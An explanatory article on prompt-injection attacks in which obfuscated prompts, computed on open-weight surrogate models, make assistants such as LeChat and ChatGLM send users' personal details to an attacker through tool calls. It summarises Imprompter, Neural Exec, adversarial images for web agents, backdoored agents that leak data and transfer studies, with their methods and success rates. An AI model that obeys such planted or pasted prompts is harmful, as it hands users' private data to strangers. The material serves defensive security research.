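# Adversarial prompts published online and run unknowingly by users or AI agents

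## What is the attack, and what does it assume?

An adversarial prompt is text that makes an AI system act against the wishes of the people who built it or use it. Usually the person who enters the prompt knows what it is for, but in this attack, the attacker publishes it online for strangers to run. A user may paste the prompt into an AI assistant without understanding it, or the assistant may process it without the user ever seeing it. The assistant then misuses its tools, such as a browser or an email account, against the user.

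*Imprompter* (Fu et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who wants to polish a cover letter. She finds a prompt for this online, runs it in her assistant, and gets what looks like an empty reply. Most people would assume the prompt was bad and try another. But the assistant has already extracted her personal details from the conversation and sent them to an attacker's server. Reading the prompt first would probably not have protected her, because it is obfuscated, meaning that it steers the model but a person cannot tell its purpose by reading it. Fu and colleagues got such prompts to work on two commercial assistants, ChatGLM and Mistral's LeChat. Mistral has since fixed the vulnerability.

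### One stream of text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and symbols. It computes which token is likely to come next given the tokens so far, adds one, and repeats. The prompt is the text someone gives the model to work from. The context is everything the model can use at a given moment, which may include the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, an uploaded file or a web page, as well as the user's latest message. The model's weights are the numbers that determine its predictions. Many companies keep their models' weights private, but others publish them. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it, and compute exactly how its predictions shift when a token in the prompt changes.

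On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, email or payments, which it operates by writing commands known as tool calls. The developer gives the model a fixed format for these calls, for instance a function name followed by a web address, and software around the model executes any output that matches. Unless the developer has built in a check, the software cannot distinguish a call the user wanted from one that somebody else wanted.

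The attack works because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The recruiter sees the CV as data and the scoring request as an instruction, but the model processes both as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token.

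Databases can have a similar flaw, where an attacker types a command into a form field and the database runs it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats the two flaws as alike in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. David C reasonably considers the comparison dangerous. Databases have a cure, the parameterised query, which guarantees that the database never treats the contents of a field as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and he suspects they never will. He prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy", a component that a party without its privileges can manipulate into using them on that party's behalf. Alice's assistant fits this description well because it could read her conversation and reach the web, and the attacker needed both.

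### Four stages

The attacker computes a prompt, publishes it, waits for it to reach a victim, and relies on the victim's assistant to write a tool call. The requirements differ considerably between stages, and some are lower than one might expect.

Computing the prompt takes the most skill. The attacker needs a surrogate, which is an open-weight model that resembles the one inside the target product, and must know the exact format of the product's tool calls. A search program then changes a draft prompt token by token, keeping the changes that make the surrogate more likely to write the tool call the attacker wants. Fu and colleagues needed a single professional graphics card for surrogates of 9 and 12 billion parameters, and three larger cards for one of 70 billion. Most runs took under a day. This costs money, but an attacker would not need a state's budget.

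The attacker also needs sample conversations for the search, because the finished prompt has to work inside a conversation that the attacker has never seen. Public data is enough for this. Fu and colleagues took 100 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 53,000 exchanges between people and ChatGPT. For the version that looks for personal details, they chose 49 conversations about job, visa and other applications from WildChat, a similar collection, and used invented details wherever the real ones had been blacked out. They used 24 of these to compute prompts and kept 25 for testing.

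The attacker does not need the product's own weights. The attacker has white-box access to the surrogate, whose weights are on the attacker's disk, but only black-box access to the product, which means sending it inputs and seeing outputs, as any customer can. Fu and colleagues did not know which weights LeChat and ChatGLM ran on. They guessed that these were close to the models the two companies had openly released, and tested the finished prompts through the ordinary web pages, within a daily quota of about 35 conversations. The attack depends on that guess because it requires transfer, the success of a prompt on a model other than the one it was computed on. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that transfer may fail for a product with no similar open-weight model.

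Publishing the prompt is comparatively easy, because the attacker doesn't need to break into anything and only has to be able to put text where people or agents will pick it up. NIST calls this capability resource control, and owning a website is enough. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) also lists social media posts, code repositories and plain email. *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* (Willison, 2024) points to prompt marketplaces, where people trade prompts they have found useful. If the attacker wants to receive a user's private data (exfiltration), they also need a server.

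After that the attacker mostly waits, and success depends more on chance. The attacker has no access to the victim's account and no software on the victim's machine, so they cannot see which product the victim uses. Products differ in their tool-call formats, so a prompt computed for one may well not work on another. The victim's context must also contain something worth stealing when the prompt runs. Conversations about job and visa applications are likely to, since the test conversations that Fu and colleagues used contained an average of 7.4 pieces of identifying information each. An attacker can improve the odds by choosing where to publish, and Greshake and colleagues mention targeting people who search for a particular topic.

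Finally, the model has to write the tool call exactly. When the attack failed on LeChat and ChatGLM, the assistant had usually printed a list of keywords from the conversation as plain text, without the tool-call format, so the software had nothing to execute. Occasionally it wrote the correct string inside a block of displayed code, which the software didn't execute either.

The product must also offer a tool that reaches the outside world. Fu and colleagues surveyed existing agents and found that most could open web addresses in some way, if only by loading an image into the chat window, and they designed their attacks to use this ability. Meta's assistant was an exception because its software deleted any web address the model generated, so they built their own agent on Meta's open-weight Llama model and attacked that instead. Whether a product meets this requirement depends mostly on what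 the developer chose to connect to the model.

### Who runs the prompt

The prompt can reach the model in two ways. On the user route, a person runs it, so it carries the user's authority. On the agent route, an agent reads it in outside content while doing another task, such as summarising a page or sorting email.

Greshake and colleagues described attacks through both users and AI agents in 2023. For the user route, they cited an exploit in which an attacker's website adds a malicious prompt to text the user copies, and the user pastes both into ChatGPT. They also imagined baiting users with a line like "you won't believe the answer" and writing the instructions in a language the victim doesn't read, roughly a low-tech version of the obfuscated prompt. For the agent route, they hid instructions in a web page and had an assistant in the browser's sidebar read it.

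The distinction matters because developers want their models to rank instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's ranking the "chain of command". Every instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. The first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, ranked the platform highest, followed by the developer, the user and then tools. A passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* adds that file attachments, tool outputs and text in quotation marks are untrusted data, and that the model must treat any instructions in them as information. In the next version, the model was to ignore untrusted data altogether by default, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

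A model that followed this ranking perfectly would be safe on the agent route from planted prompts, which are instructions placed in a web page or other content for an AI system to read, because a web page has no authority to give commands. The same model could still give away Alice's details on the user route, because she pasted the prompt in as her own request and the model is supposed to carry out her requests. The 2024 rule would have protected her if she had put the prompt in quotation marks and asked what it does, but people looking for help with a cover letter don't do that. Other rules might still prevent the leak, since OpenAI also asks its models to weigh irreversible actions and to spare users bad surprises. But the model would then have to judge the action itself, because the prompt's origin would not show that anything was wrong.

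The same split applies to defences built outside the model. David C recommends a rule from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then lose access to the sensitive tools. The rule changes nothing for Alice, because the software identifies her as the source of the text. Any defence that relies on identifying who wrote a text will have the same limitation. The remaining defences for the user route are to examine the text itself, ask the user before a tool call goes out, or limit what the tools can do for anyone.

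Obfuscation matters most when a user runs the prompt, because the user may read it first. It matters less when an agent takes the prompt from a web page, because the page can carry plain English in code that browsers do not display, where readers will not notice it.

### Jailbreaks, poisoned data and backdoored models

The attack differs from jailbreaking, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because the search method in *Imprompter* comes from jailbreak research. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to supply something the vendor forbids, such as code for a phishing site. Alice wants nothing forbidden, and the action the prompt triggers doesn't appear forbidden either. Fu and colleagues point out that loading an image can be legitimate or a theft, depending on the task. Training a model to refuse requests for phishing code therefore does little to protect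 Alice.

NIST draws a similar distinction between direct prompting attacks, where the attacker is the system's primary user, and indirect prompt injection, where the attacker tampers with outside material that the model will take in. An attacker's prompt that a user runs unknowingly does not quite fit either category, because it arrives in the user's own message. Greshake and colleagues count it as indirect, which seems the better choice if the term means an attack on a well-meaning user through instructions placed in material the model processes.

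Unlike this attack, data poisoning and backdoors change the model. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts bad examples into the data a model learns from. Some training sets are published as lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. With a backdoor, the attacker trains the model. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) open-weight models to steal user data when certain everyday words appeared. The trigger was the name of a streaming program in one test and the name of a dementia drug in another. The model would then look up what it had stored about the user and send it out disguised as a search request. In their scenario, the attacker offers the altered model for download as a specialist assistant, and the victim installs it.

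The victim of a backdoored model suffers much the same loss as Alice, but can delete the model and download a clean one. That wouldn't help Alice, because her model was already clean. Her attacker downloaded public conversations and open weights to compute a prompt, and changed neither. Vetting every training document would therefore give a company no protection against this attack.

### From hand-written to computed prompts

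The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first, the attackers were mostly people probing a chatbot they were using themselves. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues asked what would happen if the prompt came from someone other than the user. Willison credited them that April with the name "indirect prompt injection".

They tested the idea on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on mock applications built on OpenAI's models with search, email, an address book and a simple memory. In one mock application, an email contained instructions that made the model forward them to the user's contacts, so the prompt spread like a worm. In another, the model saved part of the attack to its memory, and the attack took control of it again in a later session. A prompt hidden in a web page made Bing Chat draw a user into small talk to learn the user's real name. Bing Chat ended the session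 when a user typed a jailbreak, but accepted similar text from a web page.

Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks could work, but did not measure how often they would. To avoid harming anyone, they put no prompts on the public web and had Bing Chat read pages stored on their own computers. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs. Still, the prompts took almost no effort to write. Many worked on the first try, and the researchers left in the spelling mistakes to show how little effort was needed.

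Apart from one disguised with a standard encoding, these prompts were ordinary instructions, and anyone who read one could see what it was for. In 2023, jailbreak researchers published a method for computing prompts from a model's weights, which gave attackers a way to get past a human reader. In early 2024, Pasquini and colleagues used computed gibberish to strengthen an injection, a technique they called Neural Exec, but the gibberish surrounded instructions in plain English, and they did not show it working on commercial agents. In October 2024, *Imprompter* hid the instructions as well, and designed them to produce a tool call whose content depends on the victim's conversation. Willison thought the obfuscation was the new part, since stealing data through image addresses was already a familiar trick.

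Greshake and colleagues argued that injection was worrying because it took so little skill and almost no knowledge of the model. A computed prompt loses some of that advantage, because the attacker again needs weights, hardware and a surrogate model close enough to the target.

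## How is an obfuscated prompt computed?

Training a language model means adjusting its weights little by little until it predicts the desired text. *Imprompter* keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the prompt instead. The attacker collects examples of the tool calls they want and scores a draft prompt by how likely it makes the surrogate to write those calls. A program then looks for small changes to the prompt that improve the score. Most of this method comes from jailbreak research, but Fu and colleagues had to change parts of it.

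### The examples and the score

Each example pairs a past conversation with the tool call that would steal information from it. Fu and colleagues wanted a prompt that makes the model pick out the informative words in any conversation and send them to the attacker's server as part of a web address. They built the examples from the 100 ShareGPT conversations and used another 100 for testing. To choose the informative words, they openly asked the surrogate for a few keywords from each conversation, then put its answer into the target product's tool-call format. The search therefore only has to find a prompt that triggers a choice the model already makes when asked.

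The version that steals personal details took more manual work. Starting from a draft by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Fu and colleagues marked the names, contact details, ID numbers and similar items in the WildChat conversations. They also added a few words on what each user was trying to do.

With only one example conversation, the search could succeed by finding a prompt that makes the model recite that conversation's keywords, which would be useless against other users. A prompt that scores well on 100 different conversations almost has to make the model take keywords from whichever conversation is in its context.

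For the score, suppose the context holds a conversation $c$ followed by the draft prompt $x$. The model gives some probability, at first usually a tiny one, to the attacker's tool call $y$ as its reply. This is the product of the probabilities of the call's tokens, each given the tokens before it. The search tries to minimise the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of that probability over the $N$ examples:

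$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P(y_j \mid c_j, x)$$

A prompt that made every call certain would have a loss of zero. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token of the call adds a penalty, which is large if the model assigns that token a low probability.

Fu and colleagues then add a second term, which jailbreak researchers did not need. It is the same average, computed only for the opening of the tool call. This opening is identical in every example and contains things like the function name and the attacker's address. A weight controls how much the second term counts.

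### Why a tool call has to be exact

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the search method that *Imprompter* adapts. The method looks for a string of tokens that makes a model answer harmful requests. It targets only the start of the reply, a phrase in which the model agrees and repeats the request, because a model that has begun by agreeing will usually carry on. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because many different answers would serve the attacker equally well, and because the string should work for many requests. The attack can also succeed without producing the exact phrase, since a model that opens with "Certainly" instead of "Sure" has still agreed.

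The software that executes tool calls tolerates far fewer errors. In an invented tool call of twenty tokens, the first six are fixed format and the other fourteen spell out keywords from the conversation. The table compares two draft prompts on this one example, with made-up probabilities.

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first format token | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Probability of each of the other five format tokens | 0.99 | 0.99 |
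| Probability of each keyword token | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Loss without the extra term | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| Chance that the whole opening is correct | 19% | 94% |
| Loss with the opening counted a second time | 3.46 | 1.91 |

On the plain loss, draft A looks slightly better. It is nearly perfect on nineteen tokens out of twenty. But the remaining token is the one that starts the call, so four times out of five the model starts some other reply and the software has nothing to execute. Draft B often gets a keyword "wrong", which hardly matters, because the attacker then receives a different word from the same conversation. Counting the opening twice reverses the ranking. (The example ignores the closing bracket, which also has to be right.)

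Getting a model to produce an exact output is harder than getting it to comply, but it is possible. On Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, Zou and colleagues got harmful behaviour in 99 of 100 cases when any compliant answer counted, and an exact match in 88 of 100 when the model had to reproduce a given string. Those strings were fixed in advance, whereas a call that steals keywords has to be different for every victim.

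The exact tool call is not always the attacker's best target, however. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tried the same kind of search on agents in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, banking, travel booking and messaging. In a small comparison, a sentence in which the agent agrees to the attacker's task worked better as a target than the tool call. They think tool calls in JSON, a common data format, are long and easy to break. But their prompts stated the attacker's task in plain English between two stretches of computed tokens, and the agent's context already described its tools, so an agent that agreed had everything it needed to write the call. The prompts in *Imprompter* contain no readable task, so agreement alone would achieve little, and the target has to specify what the agent should do.

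### Searching through text

The loss measures how good a draft is, but not how to improve it. Text is discrete, meaning that a program can only replace a token outright or leave it alone, not adjust it slightly. Testing every replacement is impractical. A prompt of 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 would give four million possible single replacements, and the program would have to run the model on the example conversations for each one, all to change one token.

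Greedy coordinate gradient search, the method of Zou and colleagues, uses calculus to decide which replacements are worth testing. A token enters the model as a long list of zeros with a single one marking its place in the vocabulary. No text corresponds to a list with 0.01 in some other place, but the model's arithmetic works on it perfectly well, so a program can compute how fast the loss would change if that entry grew. This rate of change is the gradient. Write $g_{i,v}$ for the gradient at position $i$ of the prompt and vocabulary entry $v$. If $x_i$ is the token now at that position, the loss after replacing it with $v$ is roughly

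$$\mathcal{L}(x_{i \to v}) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + g_{i,v} - g_{i,x_i}$$

One backward pass through the model gives these estimates for every position and every token at once. They are rough because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping a whole token is a large change. The program uses them only to shortlist the most promising replacements at each position. It then picks some of these at random, runs the model on each altered prompt to get the true loss, keeps the replacement with the lowest loss, and repeats the process.

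*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) likewise explicitly separates suggesting replacements, which uses the gradient, from choosing among them, which uses the true loss. Because the true loss determines the final choice, the gradient need not be exact, and a prediction that takes less compute can replace it. The gradient may matter even less than this suggests, since Hofer and colleagues found that random replacements worked about as well in their tests on agents.

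Two earlier techniques, HotFlip and AutoPrompt, already used gradients to propose replacement tokens. AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas Zou and colleagues compare candidates from all positions in each round. They describe this change as seemingly minor, but it raised the success rate at producing exact strings from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with their method.

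The search takes more computation for tool calls than for jailbreaks. The original method used a single turn of conversation and a fixed target sentence. Fu and colleagues place the prompt after a conversation of several turns, and each conversation has a different target. To save time, they score each round of replacements on a random sample of the conversations, and keep a list of the best prompts so far to evaluate at the end.

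### Making the result unreadable

The search keeps whatever tokens raise the probability of the tool call, even English words that reveal the prompt's purpose, because the loss does not reward a prompt for being hard to read. Without further constraints, the search can therefore produce a prompt that works but that a careful reader would distrust.

Fu and colleagues solve this by removing tokens from the list of permitted replacements. One of their masks removes every English word, so the search has to achieve the same effect with unusual symbols and words from other languages, such as Russian, Chinese and Hindi. This produced an obfuscated prompt most of the time. The mask leaves fewer prompts to choose from, but so many prompts seem to produce the same output that a good one usually remains.

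They also excluded the special tokens that chat software reserves for marking a change of speaker, because real products handle these tokens unpredictably. Stripping such tokens from user input is sensible, but it will not stop these prompts, which do not contain them.

The evidence that people cannot read the prompts is somewhat indirect. Fu and colleagues took high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns the text a low probability, as a sign of obfuscation. This is reasonable for strings that mix several alphabets and punctuation. But users who can't tell what such a string does may still become suspicious and decline to paste it, and perplexity doesn't measure how many would.

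### Results on the surrogates in 2024

Fu and colleagues used Mistral Nemo, GLM-4 and Llama 3.1 70B as their text surrogates. The runs that produced the prompts they report took 6 to 44 hours. The shortest run was on Llama, even though it is the largest of the three models.

A prompt takes much longer to compute if it has to work across many tasks. Using a newer graphics card and a model of only 4 billion parameters, Hofer and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to compute a prompt for a single known task, and about 22 hours for a general one.

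The table gives the results on the 100 test conversations, with three attempts at each. In each cell, the first figure is for the computed prompt and the second is for an ordinary English prompt the researchers wrote by hand for the same purpose. Where they report two computed prompts for a target, the table shows the one with more valid calls.

| Surrogate and tool | Valid tool calls (%) | Extracted words that occur in the conversation (%, valid calls only) | Sent text judged informative by GPT-4o (%, all attempts) |
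|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, image link | 90 / 86 | 87 / 86 | 84 / 38 |
| GLM-4, image link | 90 / 0 | 77 / none | 71 / 0 |
| GLM-4, browser, words sent as a search query | 92 / 32 | 86 / 6 | 92 / 0 |
| GLM-4, browser, words sent as a page path | 87 / 64 | 83 / 48 | 73 / 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, browser | 82 / 72 | 89 / 92 | 78 / 71 |

The computed prompts produced a valid call more often than the English prompt on every target, but by widely varying margins. On GLM-4 with the image link, the English prompt never produced a valid call. On Llama, it did so 72% of the time and extracted words slightly more accurately than the computed prompt, so the main benefit of about six hours of computing was to disguise what the prompt does.

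The middle column leaves out every attempt in which the call was malformed, so a prompt that rarely works can still look precise. It also counts any word that occurs in the conversation, even an uninformative one. On Mistral Nemo, the English prompt scores as well as the computed one on this measure, but GPT-4o found something informative in less than half as many of the English prompt's attempts. Fu and colleagues consider GPT-4o an unreliable judge, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

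The trade-off is sharper for personal details. On Mistral Nemo, the best computed prompt produced a valid call in every test, compared with 40% of tests for the English prompt. Among valid calls, the English prompt did slightly better. Personal data made up 85% of what it sent, compared with 80% for the computed prompt, and it captured 51% of the details in the conversation, compared with 47%. Multiplying the share of details captured by the rate of valid calls, the computed prompt leaked roughly 47% of a user's details per attempt and the English prompt roughly 20%.

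On GLM-4, the same calculation favors plain English for an attacker who expects nobody to read the prompt. The better computed prompt produced valid calls 92% of the time but captured only 22% of the details, or about 20% per attempt. The English prompt produced valid calls 52% of the time and captured 61% of the details, or about 32% per attempt.

The comparison has two flaws. Each search ended with ten finalists, and Fu and colleagues report the best performer, apparently chosen on the test conversations themselves, which slightly inflates the computed prompts' results. They also wrote only one English prompt for each target, and a patient attacker would have tried several. But neither flaw could explain a jump from 0 to 90% on GLM-4. The results are good evidence that the search works on a model whose weights the attacker has, at least for models of that generation. The attacker's real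 target is a product, and the prompts also worked on the products LeChat and ChatGLM, though somewhat less well.

### Wrapping a readable instruction

Some months earlier, *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) had used the same kind of search to compute only part of an injected prompt. The paper divides the prompt into a payload, which is the attacker's instruction in ordinary language, and a trigger, which gets the model to carry it out. People had been writing triggers by hand, typically telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. *Neural Exec* leaves the payload readable and computes the trigger, a short string before the payload and another after it.

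They first give the model the payload alone and record its reply as the target. Then they bury the payload in a longer prompt with a different task, such as translating a text, and search for a trigger that makes the model still give the recorded reply. They vary the payloads and surrounding tasks throughout the search, so the finished trigger is meant to work with any instruction in any document. They also give more weight to the first tokens of the reply, because a reply that starts wrongly tends to continue wrongly. The extra term in *Imprompter* is similar but has a different purpose.

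On four open-weight models, the triggers succeeded in 91% of tests on average, at least twice the rate of the best of twelve hand-written ones. Another language model judged success, and a test counted as a success even if the model also did the original task. The tasks involved only text, with no tools. Hofer and colleagues similarly placed a plain instruction between computed tokens, but they required the agent to carry out the action in AgentDojo. Their success rate was about 24% on the more vulnerable of their two open models. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks differ, but the 91% doesn't measure how often the triggers would hijack agents.

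A Neural Exec trigger works with any instruction, so the attacker can compute it once and reuse it with different payloads. An *Imprompter* prompt is computed for one action and one tool-call format, and the attacker has to run the search again for another, but it hides the instruction. Anyone who reads a Neural Exec prompt will see the attacker's instruction in plain language, surrounded by strange characters, which makes it a poor fit for the user route. On the agent route, there may be no one reading the prompt.

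Pasquini and colleagues also designed their triggers to survive the way many AI applications process documents. These applications cut a document into chunks and give the model only those that seem relevant to the user's question, which can split an injected prompt or discard it. The triggers were therefore computed to fit on a single line and change the apparent topic of the surrounding text as little as possible. In a simulation with chunks of 500 characters, a common default, about 80% of the prompts reached the model intact.

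Their triggers also contain patterns that defenders could look for. Many include stray pieces of program code, particularly comment marks and closing brackets with no matching opening bracket. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that these act as a short instruction to disregard the preceding text, since models learn from code and prose together. Other triggers contain near-copies of the tags that separate instructions from other text in the model's input, because the search was not allowed to use the real tags. A filter could look for such fragments in ordinary prose, though an attacker could respond by placing the payload inside well-formed code. A list of known triggers would help much less, because two triggers generated with the same settings but different random starting points shared only 5% of their tokens.

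### Images

An attacker can also compute an image to use in place of a text prompt. This is easier because pixel values, unlike words, can be changed slightly. The gradient indicates a useful change for every pixel at once, so the program can adjust the whole image in small steps without shortlisting and testing replacements. It only has to keep the values within the range that the image file allows. An image also has far more values to adjust than a text prompt has tokens.

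In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that the text methods of the time could not reliably attack safety-trained models, even where brute force showed that harmful inputs existed. Models that accept pictures were easy to attack. They guessed that better text methods would achieve the same control, and Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published their search a month later.

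Fu and colleagues tested their image version on PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion parameters that takes images and text. The user attaches the image and types their own question, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. The researchers therefore computed the images using many possible questions, most about the image and some unrelated to it. PaliGemma was too weak to supply good keywords for the training examples, so they used keywords from Llama.

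The researchers' six pictures produced valid tool calls in 82 to 88% of cases, about as often as the text prompts did on larger models. Between 73 and 86% of the words in those calls came from the conversation. The changes were often visible as noise, although they were hard to spot on a picture of frosted doughnuts with a blurred background. The attacker can tolerate some noise, because a person who sees it still cannot tell what it makes the model do. The researchers ran all these tests on their own machines because they found no suitable commercial agent with image input.

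More recent work has put the pictures on web pages, where an agent sees them in a screenshot, and has checked what happens after the model writes its output. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed computed patches on controlled pages and gave open agents harmless jobs that involved visiting those pages. The patches were meant to make an agent run a command on the user's computer, such as one to copy a private key or delete a folder. Across 600 cases, the model wrote the attacker's text in 84.5%, the agent's software recognised it as the intended action in 47.0%, and the computer changed as the attacker wanted in 20.3%.

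A success rate therefore depends heavily on which stage the researchers count as success. The *Imprompter* figures for valid calls are closest to the middle stage, because they measure whether the output matches the format the software recognizes. Fewer attacks probably fail after that stage when the output is an image link, which the chat window loads automatically, than when it is a command like those in Liu and colleagues' tests, where the agent had to open a terminal and then type into it.

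An attacker can avoid much of the loss by planning for the later stages. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make shopping and booking agents choose the attacker's item from a page. Such agents typically number the items on the page and reply with a number, but the numbering changes whenever the page loads differently. Earlier image attacks had trained towards one fixed reply, which could refer to someone else's product once the numbering changed. Han and colleagues instead computed their images against many rearranged versions of the page. They also analysed the agent's code to find which tokens of the reply decide what the browser does, and focused the search on those tokens, much as *Imprompter* focuses on the opening of the tool call.

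They succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average, counting only actions that the browser carried out, against 17.4% for the strongest earlier method. Picking the wrong product departs less from the user's task than running a stranger's command does, which may partly explain why the rate in *AgentHijack* was lower, at 20.3%. Both groups computed their pictures using the weights of the models they were attacking, which the attacker of a commercial product doesn't have.

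## Does a prompt trained on an open model work on other models?

An attacker who targets a commercial assistant usually has to train the prompt on one model and use it on another. In 2024 this worked on two products whose makers had also released open models. Researchers disagree about how well it works when the target's maker has not released a related open model, partly because they have measured different things.

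### LeChat and ChatGLM in 2024

In its product tests, *Imprompter* ran both the prompts that steal personal details and its plain-English prompt once on each of the 25 held-out job and visa conversations.

| Product and prompt | Valid tool calls (%) | Personal data as a share of what was sent (%, valid calls only) | Share of the user's personal data captured (%, valid calls only) | Personal data leaked per run (%) |
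|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, computed prompt | 100 | 70.4 | 41.2 | 41 |
| LeChat, plain English | 44.0 | 80.2 | 48.2 | 21 |
| ChatGLM, computed prompt A | 96.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGLM, computed prompt B | 92.0 | 34.7 | 63.0 | 58 |
| ChatGLM, plain English | 40.0 | 89.1 | 48.1 | 19 |

The last column multiplies the rate of valid calls by the share of data captured. On LeChat, the English prompt was slightly more accurate when it worked, but it worked in only 11 of 25 conversations. The computed prompt worked in all 25, so it leaked about twice as much data overall. With so few conversations, its true success rate could be as low as about 86%, but the gap between the two prompts is still far too large to be chance. These figures describe LeChat in September 2024, before Mistral's fix.

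The paper's summary reports a "nearly 80% success rate" for the attack on LeChat, but none of the computed prompt's results on LeChat match that figure. It probably comes from the local surrogate, where the same prompt had a precision of 79.8%. The prompt's precision on LeChat was 70.4%. Precision is the share of the stolen text that is personal data, which is not what most readers would think "success rate" means.

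On ChatGLM, prompt A made a valid call in 24 of 25 conversations but leaked none of the user's details, because each call sent only a single term from the prompt itself. Prompt B leaked more than any other prompt on either product. On the surrogate, however, A had leaked roughly 20% of a user's details per attempt and B roughly 15%, so an attacker who used local testing to choose one prompt to publish would have chosen A.

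Fu and colleagues suspect that the model behind ChatGLM was much larger than their 9-billion-parameter surrogate and substantially different from it. They did not have this concern about LeChat. They label the LeChat version they tested "Nemo", which is also the name of the surrogate they used for it, so that result may be more a test of the same model in a different product than a test of transfer.

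The English prompt's results changed less between the open models and the products than the computed prompts' results did. It leaked about 20% per attempt on the Mistral surrogate and 21% on LeChat, and about 32% on GLM-4 and 19% on ChatGLM. The computed prompts went from 20% to zero and from 15% to 58%.

The prompts that steal keywords also carried over, with some loss. The researchers tested them on 98 general conversations, after removing two that the products had flagged as harmful. The rate of valid calls fell from 90% on the surrogate to 85% on LeChat, but rose from 90% to 99% on ChatGLM. The share of stolen words that occurred in the conversation fell from 87% to 70% on LeChat and from 77% to 63% on ChatGLM. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to the products' more elaborate replies, which often included code blocks, search results or plots, while the conversations used in the search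 contained only plain text. Because of daily quotas, they could not run the English prompts in this test, so it does not show how much the search improved on them.

### Why the surrogate has to be close

The search tests each draft only on the surrogate, so the finished prompt is fitted to that model's weights. An English instruction works through the meaning of its words, which any capable model has learned from similar text, but a string of mixed symbols works through associations that happen to exist in the surrogate. Another model will react the same way only if it has similar associations. This is more likely when both models come from the same company, because they often share training data and methods.

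A prompt may also fail to transfer because different model families split text into tokens differently. The search chooses tokens, but the attacker publishes text, which the target splits into tokens again. The target may therefore process a very different sequence from the one the search found. This can happen even on the model used for the search, because two neighbouring tokens may merge when the software reads the finished string. Hofer and colleagues therefore discarded any candidate whose tokens changed when they converted it to text and back.

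An attacker can make a prompt less dependent on one model by optimizing it on several. The search then minimizes the average loss across these surrogate models, which favours strings that work on each of them, just as using many example conversations favours prompts that work in any conversation.

### Two later studies

In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues computed prompts on a single small open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and ran them unchanged on seven other models in AgentDojo. They used 20 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, and only prompts that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B. An attack counted as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task, such as sending an email or moving money.

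Prompts trained on Qwen3-4B to work across many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on that model. They succeeded 36.0% of the time on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 29.6% on one with 235 billion. The rate was 22.3% on a version of the largest model that reasons at length before answering. Outside the Qwen family, the rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since the largest Qwen model is nearly 60 times the size of Qwen3-4B and was still fairly vulnerable, Hofer and colleagues conclude that size alone is not the main barrier to transfer. Differences in design and training between families seem to matter more.

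Wang, Jia and Gong report much better transfer in *ObliInjection* (2025). They attacked systems that combine text from many sources, such as a tool that summarizes a shop's customer reviews. The attacker controls one review out of 100 and does not know where it will appear in the model's input. To make the planted text work in any position, they averaged the loss over many random orderings when computing it. Like Hofer and colleagues, they placed a readable instruction between two stretches of computed tokens. The instruction was to print a fixed sentence, such as one calling the product useless.

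Wang and colleagues attacked models whose weights they didn't have by searching for prompts on up to five small open models, using only tokens that all of these surrogates share. The success rate on Falcon3-7B, an open model they left out of the search, rose from 0% with one surrogate to 95.6% with four.

GPT-4o was harder to attack, and prompts from five surrogates succeeded 24.0% of the time. The rate rose to 95.2% when the researchers also used GPT-4o's token probabilities, which its API returned for the 20 most likely tokens at each position of a reply. This let them score drafts on GPT-4o itself while using the open models to generate suggestions. The search took about 120,000 queries. The resulting prompts then worked 87.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not used in the search.

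| Study | Computed on | Tested on | What counted as success | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Three larger Qwen3 models | Completed action | 22–36 |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Completed action | under 2 |
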